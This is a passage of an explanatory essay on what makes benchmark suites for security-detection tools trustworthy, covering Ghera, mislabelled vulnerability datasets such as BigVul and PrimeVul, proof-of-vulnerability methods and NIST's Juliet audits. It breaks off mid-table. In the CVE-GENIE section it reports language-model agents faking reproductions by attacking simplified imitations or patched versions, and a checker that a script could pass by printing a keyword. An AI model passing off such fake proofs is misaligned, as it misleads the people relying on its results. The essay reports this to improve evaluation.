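# What makes a benchmark suite for security-detection tools trustworthy: rigour, reproducibility, fairness and comparability

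## What a shared benchmark suite does and the four properties asked of it

A security-detection tool is a program or AI system that examines code, files, network traffic or behaviour and reports security problems. Developers run these tools on software before releasing it, and network operators run them on live traffic. The tools often disagree, so anyone choosing one needs to know which reports to believe. A benchmark suite helps by providing a shared collection of test cases with known answers, and rules for running tools on them and scoring the results.

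Mitra and Ranganath (2017) list four properties that comparisons of security-detection tools need before a developer can trust them: rigour, reproducibility, fairness and comparability. They had built Ghera, a collection of small Android apps that each contain one known security flaw. The four properties cover much of what can go wrong with a security benchmark. A major omission is whether the test cases resemble the code that tools analyse in practice, which the older field of computer-performance benchmarking gives the highest priority.

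### Detection tools and their verdicts

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. It has to approximate what the program might do, so it may report behaviour that can never happen. Dynamic analysis runs the program and reports what happens, but only along the paths that the test run reaches. Fuzzing, a common form of dynamic analysis, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. *EdgeMiner* (Cao, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2015) cites a figure of roughly 33% coverage for advanced dynamic testing.

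Taint analysis can work either way. It marks sensitive data at its source, such as the phone's location sensor, follows it through the program, and raises an alarm if it reaches a point where it can leak, such as a network connection. Malware detectors classify whole files or apps as harmful or harmless, rather than finding flaws in apps whose authors meant no harm. Intrusion detectors look for signs of an attack in network traffic or machine activity.

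Language models are the newest detectors. Some work inside a conventional static-analysis procedure, while others are prompted to act as an expert and reason through the code. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compares a new tool with both kinds. Agents can also run commands, write an attack and try it out. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, write that agents now report vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) faster than maintainers can review them. Their example is version 150 of the Firefox browser, in which Mozilla credited Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities. In 2025 Mozilla had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. *ChainVul* (2026) found that many of the benchmark suites used on language models are still designed for deterministic tools that can take in an entire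 code repository.

The tool's output on a test case is its verdict: a given problem is present or absent and, with many tools, where and why. Ground truth is the correct answer, which somebody has to establish without relying on the tools under test. Setting the one against the other gives four counts. A true positive (TP) is a real flaw that the tool reported. A false positive (FP) is a report with no flaw behind it. A false negative (FN) is a flaw that the tool missed, and a true negative is harmless code that the tool rightly left alone. Two ratios follow:

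- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the tool's reports that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real flaws that the tool found.

*BegBunch* (Cifuentes, Hoermann and colleagues, 2009) reports counts for two static analysers on 171 buffer overflows (reads or writes beyond the end of a block of memory) from real open-source programs.

| Tool | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
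|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfait | 53 | 0 | 118 | 100% | 31% |
| Splint | 49 | 359 | 122 | 12% | 29% |

Each tool missed about seven flaws in ten, so their recall was similar, but Splint made 359 wrong reports alongside its 49 correct ones. Cifuentes and colleagues did not present these figures as a ranking, and there are good reasons not to read them as one. Parfait was their own tool. They ran Splint without the annotations it expects programmers to add to the code to make it more precise. The scoring program also compared each report with the place where the team had marked the bug, so a tool that correctly found a bug but reported it elsewhere in the code could be given both a false positive and a false negative.

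Neither ratio uses true negatives, which are awkward to count. In theory, one could list every safe access to a buffer, but Cifuentes and colleagues thought the resulting figure too hard to interpret. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) avoids this difficulty by including 120 "false-positive traps", pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. In one, a login function passes the user's input to a database query, which looks vulnerable to attack, but the database library makes the input harmless first.

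Recall is harder to measure than precision. An evaluator can work out a tool's precision by checking its reports one by one, but recall also depends on the flaws the tool missed, and in a large program nobody knows how many there are.

### When a third tool is the judge

Without known answers, researchers have to settle disagreements between tools another way. Mitra and Ranganath's main example is the trouble that FlowDroid, a static taint analyser for Android, has with callbacks. A callback is a method in an app that is called by the Android framework, the shared code on which every app runs.

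Cao and colleagues show how a callback can hide a leak. An app stores 42 in a variable, uses the framework to sort a list, and then sends the variable to the internet. To sort the list, the framework calls a comparison method that the app supplied, and that method replaces the 42 with the phone's GPS coordinates. An analyser that reads only the app's own code finds no call to the comparison method, so it treats the value sent as 42 and misses the leak.

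FlowDroid shipped with a list of 181 callbacks. EdgeMiner, which Cao and colleagues wrote to search the Android framework itself for callbacks, found 19,647 in Android 4.2. They added these to FlowDroid and ran the original and extended versions on 500 randomly chosen apps from Google's app store. They had asked FlowDroid's developers for the apps used in its own evaluation, but the developers could not share them for legal reasons. The extended version reported leaks in nine apps where the original had reported none.

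To check whether the nine leaks were real, the team ran the apps under TaintDroid, a dynamic taint tracker. TaintDroid confirmed a leak in four apps, detected none in three and crashed on two.

The four confirmed leaks are solid evidence that the original FlowDroid missed something, because TaintDroid detected the data leaving. The other five apps remain undecided. Cao and colleagues point out that TaintDroid may have reported nothing on three of them only because the test run never triggered the leak. So between four and nine of the new reports were correct. The experiment gives no information about leaks that both versions missed, so neither version's recall is known. Mitra and Ranganath argue that test cases with known vulnerabilities would have made the comparison simpler and more extensive, which seems right.

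They also complain that no one explained which features gave EdgeMiner its advantage. That is a little unfair to Cao and colleagues, who wrote six small leaking apps to isolate the cause. FlowDroid missed all six leaks before the extension and found all six after it. But because the team designed those apps around the construct that EdgeMiner handles, the results show only that the extension works, not how FlowDroid would compare with other tools on a neutral set.

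A shared suite takes over the role that TaintDroid played here, and it spreads the considerable work of establishing the ground truth. Cifuentes and colleagues needed two days on average to extract a single test program from a real bug. A suite also allows findings that scattered evaluations cannot produce. Ranganath and Mitra (2018), in *Are Free Android App Security Analysis Tools Effective in Detecting Known Vulnerabilities?*, reported that the tools they tried detected, between them, 30 of 42 known vulnerabilities. Without a list of all 42, nobody could have noticed the 12 that every tool missed.

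### The four definitions

Mitra and Ranganath call an evaluation rigorous if "the verdict of a technique can be verified to be true" and can also be verified to be "caused only by the reasons/explanations provided by the technique". The first condition rules out what happened with the nine apps, where one tool's output stood in for the truth. The second rules out correct verdicts reached for the wrong reason. Suppose an app leaks the user's location through a callback, and a tool flags the app because it mistook a harmless log message for a leak. A score that counts flagged apps would give the tool full credit. The definition applies only "within the context considered in the evaluation", so a verdict checked on small apps is good evidence about small apps but not necessarily about large ones.

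Reproducible here means that "evaluations can be repeated to verify the reproduction of (same) results". Even a careful evaluation fails this test if the apps it used can't be shared for legal reasons. A reproducible result can still be wrong, because a mislabelled test case will produce the same wrong score in every repetition.

An evaluation is fair if it does "not favor any specific technique". This excludes test cases chosen or built to suit one way of detecting flaws, such as the six callback apps. Mitra and Ranganath object to DroidBench, an early Android suite, because its makers tailored it to taint analysis.

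Finally, comparable means that "the results from evaluations of different techniques can be compared" because the evaluations "are controlled for subjects", which are the test cases. If one paper reports 90% recall on its own apps and another reports 80% on different apps, the first tool may be better or its apps may be easier, and a reader cannot tell which from the two figures.

According to the paper, evaluations that use a common baseline will produce fair and comparable results. A common baseline makes results comparable almost by definition, but it doesn't guarantee fairness, because the shared test cases can still favour one tool, as Mitra and Ranganath's own criticism of DroidBench shows. Fairness and comparability therefore need separate checks.

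### The characteristics that serve them

When Mitra and Ranganath began building Ghera, they found many benchmarks but very little advice on how to make a good one. After finishing, they used what they had cared about during the work to list nine characteristics of a good test case and two of a good repository.

| Characteristic | What it requires | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and technique agnostic | The test case does not depend on how any tool detects flaws | Fairness |
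| Authentic | A test case that claims to contain vulnerability X does contain it | Rigour (true verdicts) |
| Feature specific | Only the stated framework features could produce X | Rigour (right reasons) |
| Contextual | The same vulnerability in another setting, such as a much larger app, is a separate test case | Rigour (the context of a verdict) |
| Ready-to-use | The files work as supplied and leave nothing to the tester's interpretation or skill | Fairness and comparability |
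| Easy-to-use | Setting up takes little effort | Reproducibility, through wider use |
| Version specific | The test case names the platform versions on which X occurs | Rigour and reproducibility |
| Well documented | Notes describe the flaw, its cause, and how to trigger it | Reproducibility |
| Dual | An exploit comes with the vulnerability | Rigour |
| Open (repository) | Anyone can use the collection and add to it | Reproducibility |
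| Comprehensive (repository) | The collection covers almost all known vulnerabilities of the platform | Comparability |

Mitra and Ranganath explicitly link a few of these to a property. They link agnostic and ready-to-use test cases to fair evaluation and comparison, and openness to reproducibility. For the others, they describe a use that implies the property.

Of the four properties, authenticity saves the most labour. MalloDroid, a tool that looks for apps with careless checks on encrypted connections, flagged 8% of 13,500 apps as potentially vulnerable. To check these results, its developers picked 266 apps from the categories most at risk, audited the 100 most popular by hand, and found 41 that an attacker could exploit. The audit still did not exercise every part of each app. Ghera's makers wrote each flaw together with a working attack on it, which shows that the flaw can be exploited.

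Without version specificity, a benchmark suite can score the better tool lower. In 2011 researchers showed that a malicious Android app could hijack another app's background service if the service accepted start requests that didn't name a specific recipient. According to Mitra and Ranganath, Android 7.0 prohibited such requests in 2016, which removed the vulnerability. If a test case for it doesn't state the Android version, a tool for Android 7 apps would lose a point for correctly reporting nothing, while a tool that raises a false alarm would gain one.

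None of the eleven characteristics calls for a harmless counterpart to each vulnerable app, a version of the same app with the flaw repaired. "Dual" means a vulnerable app plus an app that attacks it. A tool that flagged every app would score perfect recall on a suite that met all eleven, and the suite would have no harmless cases to reveal the tool's false alarms. In *Benchmarking Bug Detection Tools*, a short position paper from the security company Fortify Software, Meftah had already asked for code that represents both a bug and its fix, because false alarms are such a concern to users.

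### What the performance benchmarkers add

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is an industry body that publishes benchmarks for processors, servers and other computer systems. Arnold (2016), in *What is a Good Benchmark?*, a presentation from inside the organisation, lists five characteristics, and Kounev (2020), in *Benchmarking Basics*, explains the same five at length:

- Relevance: the benchmark behaves like some class of real applications.
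- Reproducibility: the same configuration gives consistent results, and other testers can obtain them too.
- Fairness: systems compete on their merits, without artificial constraints.
- Verifiability: one can confirm that a result is accurate.
- Usability: people can run the benchmark without undue trouble.

Comparability does not appear, because Kounev builds comparison into the definition of a benchmark.

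Reproducibility here means both that the same tester gets the same result twice and that a stranger can rebuild the set-up and get it again. Performance results vary between runs with factors such as network traffic and the layout of data on a disk, so some benchmarks require several runs with scores close together. A static analyser with fixed rules meets the first requirement with almost no effort, but a language model may not meet it.

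Mitra and Ranganath's idea of fairness concerns the test cases. SPEC's is wider and also covers who writes the rules and what contestants may do. Kounev notes that people generally see a benchmark as fairer when a group of experts agreed on it than when a single company designed it. Rules for running a benchmark can bar stripped-down software that is fast only because it lacks security features customers need. SPEC also regulates advertising through its *Fair Use Rules*, last updated in May 2026, which bind anyone who makes public use of a result.

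Verifiability requires proof that a published score came from a proper run. This differs from rigour, which requires proof that a tool's verdict on a test case is true. A security suite could have flawless labels and still have published scores that nobody has checked. To check scores, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which publishes database benchmarks, sends in a certified auditor, while SPEC combines automatic checks with review by a committee.

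Usability matters partly because it affects whether others can reproduce a result. One of the top results on a TPC benchmark came from a system with more than 100 servers that cost over $30 million, so few people could reproduce it.

The most important addition is relevance, which Kounev ranks as perhaps the most important characteristic of a benchmark. Relevance has both a breadth (how many uses the benchmark applies to) and a degree (how closely it matches them), and a benchmark that closely matches one use tends to mean little for others. TPC (2009) illustrates the danger of misapplying a result with a joke in which engineers measure the fuel use of an idling truck and the sales department takes the figure as the truck's speed when fully loaded. SPEC's *Power and Performance Benchmark Methodology* (2025) likewise cautions against treating one benchmark as a direct indicator of performance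 in all environments.

Mitra and Ranganath touch on relevance in places. For instance, they doubt whether the program structures in DroidBench resemble those that cause vulnerabilities in real apps. But relevance is not one of their four properties, and a suite of tiny artificial programs could satisfy all four. Later authors give it more prominence. Pellew and Raza compare suites on seven points, the first of which is real code. The others are open data, open scoring code, tests for false positives, at least three scanners compared side by side, the inclusion of language models, and more than one programming language.

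Such lists call for some caution, because the people who write them have usually just built a suite. Ghera's makers judge that it meets every characteristic except comprehensiveness, and RealVuln meets six of its seven. In RealVuln, "real code" means 26 complete Python applications that their developers made vulnerable on purpose, for teaching and hacking competitions.

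## How a suite proves that its labels are true

Every test case in a benchmark suite carries a label, such as "this app leaks the user's location". If the label is wrong, tools that get the answer right lose marks. Suite builders have five main kinds of evidence for a label, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a program's code, and a fixing commit, or patch, is one that repairs a flaw.

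| Evidence | What it shows | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A working proof of vulnerability (an input or companion program that triggers the flaw) | Somebody can trigger the flaw in the stated set-up | The target is a stand-in, or the check for success is too loose |
| A test that fails before the patch and passes after it | The patch changed the faulty behaviour | The fault lies in other code, or in the test itself |
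| Expert review | Informed readers consider the code flawed | Experts disagree about what counts as a flaw |
| Inference from the fixing commit | Developers changed this code while repairing something | They changed harmless code in the same commit |
| Agreement among tools | Several tools report the same problem | The tools share blind spots and false alarms |

### An attack that anyone can repeat

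Mitra and Ranganath used working attacks to check the labels in Ghera. They searched earlier research, programmers' discussions, and Android's documentation and source code for possible flaws. For each flaw, they wrote a small app that contained it and, in most cases, a second app to attack the first. They then ran the two together on Android 4.4 to 7.1 to see whether the attack worked.

One of their test cases concerns broadcast receivers, the parts of an app that wait for messages from Android or from other apps. An app that registers a receiver while running supplies a filter describing the messages it wants. Supplying the filter also makes Android open the receiver to every app on the phone. In the vulnerable app, the receiver handles requests to send an email. The malicious app broadcasts a message that triggers this receiver, so the vulnerable app acts on its behalf.

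To run the test case, a tester builds both apps, installs them on an emulated phone, and opens the vulnerable app and then the malicious one. The tester then searches the phone's log for entries tagged "UserLeftBroadcastRecv". If the attack worked, the log contains a line about an email whose message is "I can send email without any permissions". This line shows that other apps can trigger the receiver, which is the flaw, though it doesn't confirm that an email left the phone.

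The first version of Ghera had only these two apps per test case. By the time Ranganath and Mitra used it to evaluate tools, they had added a third, a secure app without the vulnerability. The original list of characteristics had left out this harmless counterpart. With it, a tester can run the same attack against both apps and check that it succeeds on the vulnerable app and fails on the secure one.

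A failed attack on the secure app shows only that this particular attack fails. A slightly stronger claim is reasonable for Ghera, because its test cases are small enough for a careful reader to check what the attack doesn't test. The original ones had between 490 and 1,510 lines of code and configuration, with very little besides the feature under test.

The proof is weaker for the six original test cases that involve web traffic. They come with no malicious app, because the attacker sits between the phone and the web server. Ghera supplies a local server but leaves testers to choose how to intercept the traffic, so an attack might fail only because the tester set up the interception badly.

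### The same input before and after the fix

For flaws in real programs, a fixing commit usually exists, so a suite builder can run one input on the program as it was before the fix and again as it was after. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, describe both runs with a formula of the same form:

y = O(d[f], x, e)

Here y is the result and f is the function under test, run first in its vulnerable version and then in its fixed version. The driver d is the code that calls f, x is the input, and e is the environment in which everything runs. The oracle O checks whether a violation occurred. Only the version of f changes between the runs, so if O detects a violation in the first run but not in the second, the fix changed the faulty behaviour.

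This comparison can provide evidence about the cause, which a working attack lacks. It is weaker than a working attack mainly when the failing test shows an ordinary malfunction but doesn't show whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

Zhang and Chen's example comes from zstd, a compression library published by Facebook. Its developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker write past the end of an undersized output buffer. The commit that fixed it changed four functions, adding a check on the remaining space to one and only debugging messages to the other three.

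Zhang and Chen had a language-model agent build the test. Its first attempt triggered an alarm from AddressSanitizer, which watches a running program for accesses outside its blocks of memory, but the bad write was in the agent's own driver and no zstd code had run. The agent eventually found an input of 40 records that left the buffer full at the critical moment. On the old version of the library, the function that later received the check wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. On the fixed version, the same input produced an error saying that the buffer was too small.

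The first attempt shows that an alarm is not enough, because somebody still has to trace the fault to the labelled code. In another of Zhang and Chen's cases, the program failed in a calling function before the labelled function had received the disputed input. In a third, the overflow occurred both before and after the fix, so the function was flawed but the patch had not removed the flaw. A rule that required the two versions to behave differently would have mislabelled that function as safe.

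### Labels taken from patches

BigVul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ functions, labels all four zstd functions as vulnerable. Its builders collected commits that fix vulnerabilities, then labelled the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and the new versions and the functions those commits left unchanged as safe. CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul use the same rule. The rule takes little effort to apply and yields hundreds of thousands of labelled functions, enough to train a machine-learning detector.

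Developers rarely confine a commit to fixing the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the resulting labelling errors into three groups. Some functions were changed for reasons unrelated to security, such as spacing. Others are harmless but had to change to stay consistent with the repaired function. In the third group, the vulnerability arises from several functions together, so none of them is vulnerable by itself.

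Three teams have measured how often these labels are right. Ding and colleagues had three people examine 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets and decide by majority vote whether each label was right, but for BigVul and DiverseVul they used figures from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's makers. Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions per dataset. Zhang and Chen's agents tried to trigger a flaw in every function labelled vulnerable, 10,900 in BigVul and 18,945 in DiverseVul. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team upheld.

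| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% | not audited |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40%, with 14% undecided |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56%, with 32% undecided |

A sample of 50 can easily be off by ten percentage points, but in all of these measurements, more than half of the "vulnerable" functions in Devign and BigVul lack support for their label. CrossVul and CVEfixes do slightly better, with 48% and 52% of labels supported. The problem is widespread because many studies use these datasets. Risse and colleagues found that 53 of 81 papers on vulnerability detection used Devign, BigVul or a third dataset, ReVeal.

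Devign's figure is surprising because Devign paid people to do the labelling. But they judged whether each commit was related to security, and Devign then labelled every function in the chosen commits as vulnerable. SVEN manually checked the individual functions and scored 94%, though it contains only about 800 vulnerable functions. So human review helps only if the reviewers judge what the label records, which here is whether a function is vulnerable.

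Experts can also disagree when they answer the same question. Croft and colleagues judged 80% of their Devign sample to be correctly labelled, while Ding and colleagues put the figure at 24%. Ding and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their stricter definition. They counted a function as vulnerable only if it was a security risk by itself, while Croft and colleagues also counted a function that, for example, called a vulnerable one. But the definition can't explain the whole difference. Another 18% of the functions that Ding and colleagues examined were part of a flaw spread over several functions, and counting these would raise their figure to only 42%. They considered the remaining 58% irrelevant to security, so the two teams must also have disagreed about which commits were security fixes.

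Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Croft's and Risse's teams both judged the same 70 BigVul functions and agreed on 77.1% of them, where chance alone would have given 48.9%:

κ = (0.771 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.55

That is moderate agreement, and it leaves nearly a quarter of the functions in dispute, partly because reviewers can seldom judge a function without seeing the code around it. Zhang and Chen's agents agreed with Risse's team about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other, but less well with Croft's team, at 0.36.

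Duplicate functions are a further problem because a learned detector is trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. If a function appears in both, the detector can reproduce the label it memorised in training. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, and 12.7% of those in BigVul, were exact copies of functions in the training part. Some copies also have contradictory labels. Zhang and Chen counted 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, and 2,707 of them also appeared with the label "not vulnerable".

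### PrimeVul, an attempt at repair

In 2024 Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these problems without paying people to read every function. They merged the commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks before comparing functions, so that a copy with different spacing would no longer be counted as new code.

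They then kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function met one of two rules. The first accepts a function if it is the only one that the fixing commit changed. The second uses expert descriptions from the US National Vulnerability Database, which covers the entries in CVE, the public list of vulnerabilities in real products. It accepts a function if the description names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function there. In samples of 50, 86% of the labels kept under the first rule were correct, as were 92% of those kept under the second.

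The resulting dataset contained 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. Ding and colleagues put the oldest 80% in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set, and never split a commit between them. Under a random split, a detector could train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

Ding and colleagues tested StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters. They reported its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). After training on BigVul, the model scored 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to 18.05%.

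Several things besides the labels changed between the 68% score and the 3% score, so the drop doesn't measure how much bad labels had inflated the old score. PrimeVul has no duplicates between training and test, its vulnerable functions are rarer, and its test functions are newer than its training functions. The 3% also comes from a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. The drop does show that the BigVul score was a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

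Zhang and Chen come closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They took LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul's original labels, and tested it without retraining on their corrected test set. Its precision fell from 91% to 47%. When they removed the relabelled functions from the test set, precision rose to 76%. The relabelled functions therefore account for about 29 of the 44 percentage points lost, and the rest presumably comes from other changes to the test set, such as the removal of duplicates and undecided cases.

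Their audit produced much better results for PrimeVul itself. Of the 6,004 "vulnerable" labels they examined, they confirmed 92.2%, overturned 1.5% and left nearly all the others undecided. Although the share confirmed is close to the accuracy that Ding and colleagues had claimed, the two figures measure different things, because Zhang and Chen confirmed a label if they could trigger any real defect in the function, even if it wasn't the one in the CVE entry. That is also the main reason they upheld labels that Risse's team rejected. Two of the audit's authors reviewed 100 of the PrimeVul confirmations without seeing the agents' decisions, and found good support for 91. If that rate holds throughout, about 84% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels have solid evidence.

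This is still far better than BigVul, and PrimeVul remains in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (September 2026) used it as the common dataset for comparing several detection systems.

### Keeping detection tools out of the labelling

Labelling code with existing detection tools would take less work, and some dataset builders do this. D2A, for example, derives its labels by comparing a static analyser's warnings before and after a commit. Mitra and Ranganath used no detection tool to confirm the flaws in Ghera, and for that reason they call it tool and technique agnostic.

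An example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Tool A makes 70 reports, 60 of them right. Tool B makes 90 reports, all of them right, 55 of them for flaws that A also found. The suite builder uses A's 70 reports as the answer list.

| | True precision | True recall | Precision by A's list | Recall by A's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 86% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
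| Tool B | 100% | 90% | 61% | 79% |

B, the better tool, now looks much worse because it loses points for reporting the 35 flaws that A missed and for not repeating A's ten false alarms. Other tools that work like A will tend to make the same mistakes and gain points for them.

Requiring several tools to agree reduces the problem if the tools are independent. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) compared static analysers and found some pairs whose results overlapped heavily and others that were almost independent. Agreement between two tools that overlap heavily adds little. Agreement also cannot put a flaw on the list if every tool misses it, as happened with 12 of Ghera's 42 vulnerabilities.

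Zhang and Chen used AddressSanitizer, a program that reports security problems, for labelling. This does not break the rule, because AddressSanitizer reports an event in one recorded run, which anyone can repeat and inspect. A suite labelled this way would still be a poor test of AddressSanitizer itself. It would also leave out flaws that produce no memory error, such as a missing permission check, unless the builders added other oracles for them.

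### What proof costs

Working proofs are scarce because they take a lot of labour. To reproduce an old flaw, somebody has to find the right version of the program, rebuild it with the libraries of its time, and work out the input that triggers the flaw, which public advisories often omit. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that needed more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 memory vulnerabilities in Linux, or nearly ten hours each. Vul4J, a collection of Java vulnerabilities that each come with a triggering test, reportedly contains only 79 of roughly 900 candidates.

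Language-model agents have sharply cut the cost of reproducing vulnerabilities. In Ullah and colleagues' system, CVE-GENIE, one group of agents rebuilds the vulnerable program, another writes an attack, and a third writes a program to check whether the attack worked. Of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, the system reproduced 428 (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. No proof of vulnerability was publicly available for 231 of the 428.

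The agents also produced invalid proofs. When they couldn't install the vulnerable program, some built a simplified imitation and attacked that. Others installed the latest version of a package, in which the flaw no longer existed.

The checking programs could be just as unreliable. One vulnerability made sqlparse, a Python library for reading database queries, crash with a "RecursionError" when given thousands of nested brackets. The first checking program looked for that word in the output, so an attack script could have passed by printing it. A second agent, assigned to criticise the first, pointed this out. The revised program checked that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from inside sqlparse.

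Without such critics, the system reproduced only eight of 15 vulnerabilities that it could reproduce reliably with them, and false reproductions rose by 47%. But the critics are also language models, so people still need to check a sample of the proofs in a suite built this way.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the vulnerabilities in software libraries and frameworks but only 18% of those in desktop applications, partly because it couldn't operate a graphical interface. Libraries and frameworks made up 27% of the candidates but 38% of the successes. A suite that keeps only what agents can reproduce will therefore over-represent flaws that are easy for agents, which is a problem if the suite is then used to test agents.

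By October 2026, researchers could check whole datasets this way. Zhang and Chen used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 to audit all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000, or roughly $1.70 per function. The agents produced a usable result for all but 1.5% of the functions. Earlier audits were done by hand and usually covered 50 to 100 functions per dataset.

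### Proving that a flaw is absent

One input is enough to prove that a flaw exists. To prove that it doesn't, one would have to rule out every possible input, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough. Zhang and Chen therefore refused to overturn a "vulnerable" label merely because their agents had failed to trigger anything. They required evidence on seven points:

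- a complete record of the runs, with a script to repeat them
- proof that the labelled function ran
- a saved input aimed at the suspected flaw
- an oracle capable of noticing that kind of flaw
- a record of how widely the agents had searched, and why they stopped
- the complete source code of the function
- proof that the disputed line or branch ran

They also required an explanation, based on the source code, of why the attack failed, such as an existing check that blocks the dangerous input.

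These demands came from real mistakes. BigVul's copy of one function has only 23 of its 129 lines, and it compiles and runs without fault because the missing part contains the faulty memory access. In two other cases, the agents reached the labelled function, but the lines that the patch changed never ran.

Zhang and Chen overturned 6,819 labels under these rules and left 7,981 undecided. The blinded reviewers agreed with 272 of the 281 reversals they checked. But this evidence concerns only the suspected flaw, so a function relabelled "non-vulnerable" could still have another. The corrected dataset also contains more than 500,000 functions labelled harmless from the start, and the audit did not test those labels.

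A suite can establish absence more easily if it labels weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a weakness, which is code that could go wrong in some execution, from a vulnerability, which an attacker can use in the complete system. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Walia, 2020) gives the example of a dozen lines that pass text to a database without any protection. Those lines have a weakness, but there is no vulnerability if a filter elsewhere in the system removes every dangerous string. Ruling out a vulnerability may therefore require examining the whole system, whereas a weakness can be judged from a limited piece of code.

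A sound static analyser can prove that a program is free of certain weaknesses. It considers every value that a variable might take and warns wherever it can't rule out an error, so it may raise false alarms. Suppose a program divides 1776 by x, but only after checking that x is not zero. An analyser that stores the possible values of x as a single range can't represent "every integer except zero", so it keeps zero in the range and warns about the division. But if a sound analyser gives no warning about a division, no run of the program can divide by zero there, provided the analyser has no bugs and models the computer correctly.

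NIST ran two such analysers, Astrée and Frama-C, on Juliet, a suite of small C programs originally developed by the US National Security Agency. Each test case has a "bad" function with a flaw and one or more "good" functions with the flaw repaired. Juliet's developers inserted the flaws deliberately, so one would expect the labels to be almost perfect.

*SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Ribeiro, 2016) describes how Frama-C's reports exposed three systematic, unintended flaws affecting 416 test cases in Juliet. NIST corrected these and other problems in version 1.3. It also wrote a program to extract the type and location of every known flaw from comments in the code, and used the results to compile a new answer list. The comments were inconsistent, and sometimes the good and bad code had identical comments.

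When Black and Walia compared this list with the analysers' warnings, every mismatch meant that something was wrong or at least needed explaining. If a sound analyser gave no warning at a listed flaw, either the analyser or the list was mistaken. A warning with no listed flaw was either a false alarm or a flaw missing from the list. Among the errors that came to light were:

- thousands of missing entries for reads outside a buffer, and 552 for writes outside one
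- 576 missing integer overflows (results too large for the variable that holds them)
- 72 entries for flaws that NIST had already repaired
- 38 test cases in which the supposedly good code was itself wrong

Some entries in the list pointed to the wrong line. In one group of test cases, the program reserves only enough memory for a pointer when it needs room for a structure containing two numbers. The list put the error at the line that stores the first number, which still fits in the reserved memory. The program goes out of bounds when it stores the second.

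A correct report of a flaw missing from the list would have counted as a false alarm. In *Tools used to compare static analysis results*, a message to an online discussion group, Black wrote that the list "should" give every error, and explained that the quotation marks were there because NIST knew of mistakes in it. Other deliberately constructed programs also had unexpected bugs. "Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus", a post by Maroneze (2019), describes running Frama-C on C programs that NIST used in the same exercise, which came from a hacking contest.

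Detection tools can be used this way without deciding the labels, as long as they only show people where to look. Black and Walia generally settled the mismatches by reading the code and, for some, consulting the C language standard. But they also made allowances for Frama-C. They dropped the tests of one notoriously unsafe function because Frama-C's library did not model it properly, and skipped another group that Frama-C did not warn about. They reported that Frama-C had found all 18,826 of the remaining flaws. The exercise was therefore a better test of Juliet than of Frama-C, though it could not expose errors in test cases that neither analyser examined.

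## How to check that a tool was right for the right reason

For Mitra and Ranganath, rigour requires both true labels and evidence that a tool reached its verdict for the reason it reports. Developers act on that reason, so if a report identifies the wrong line, they may fix that line and leave the flaw in place.

A suite can make this easy to check by using test cases with only one flaw each. Ghera's apps are small and each contains one known flaw, so a report of the right kind of flaw almost certainly refers to that one. In a large program with many flaws, somebody has to work out which flaw, if any, each report describes.

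### Matching reports to flaws

Most tools report a type of weakness and a place in the code, and both can be awkward to match. The types in the CWE catalogue overlap. In *Evaluating Bug Finders*, Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues give the example of a stack-based buffer overflow, which is a special case of an out-of-bounds write. The two have separate CWE numbers, and a report under either would be correct. The team therefore sorted the CWE types into 24 broader groups before scoring.

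A flaw's location is harder to check because one flaw can involve several places. A program might read a length from a network packet in one function, fail to check it in another and write past the end of a buffer in a third. One tool may report the missing check and another the bad write.

NIST's SATE VI exercise, in which toolmakers ran static analysers on programs with known bugs, used traces to check whether a tool was right for the right reason. For each bug, Delaitre and colleagues recorded the steps that lead to it, such as the declaration of an important variable, and the "sink", the operation where the damage happens. If they had an input that triggered the bug, they ran the program on it to see which functions called which. Otherwise they worked out the steps by hand. Analysts then compared the tools' warnings with the trace and chose one of five ratings.

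| Rating | What the tool reported |
|---|---|
| Miss | Nothing relevant |
| Hint | Something that might lead a reviewer to the bug |
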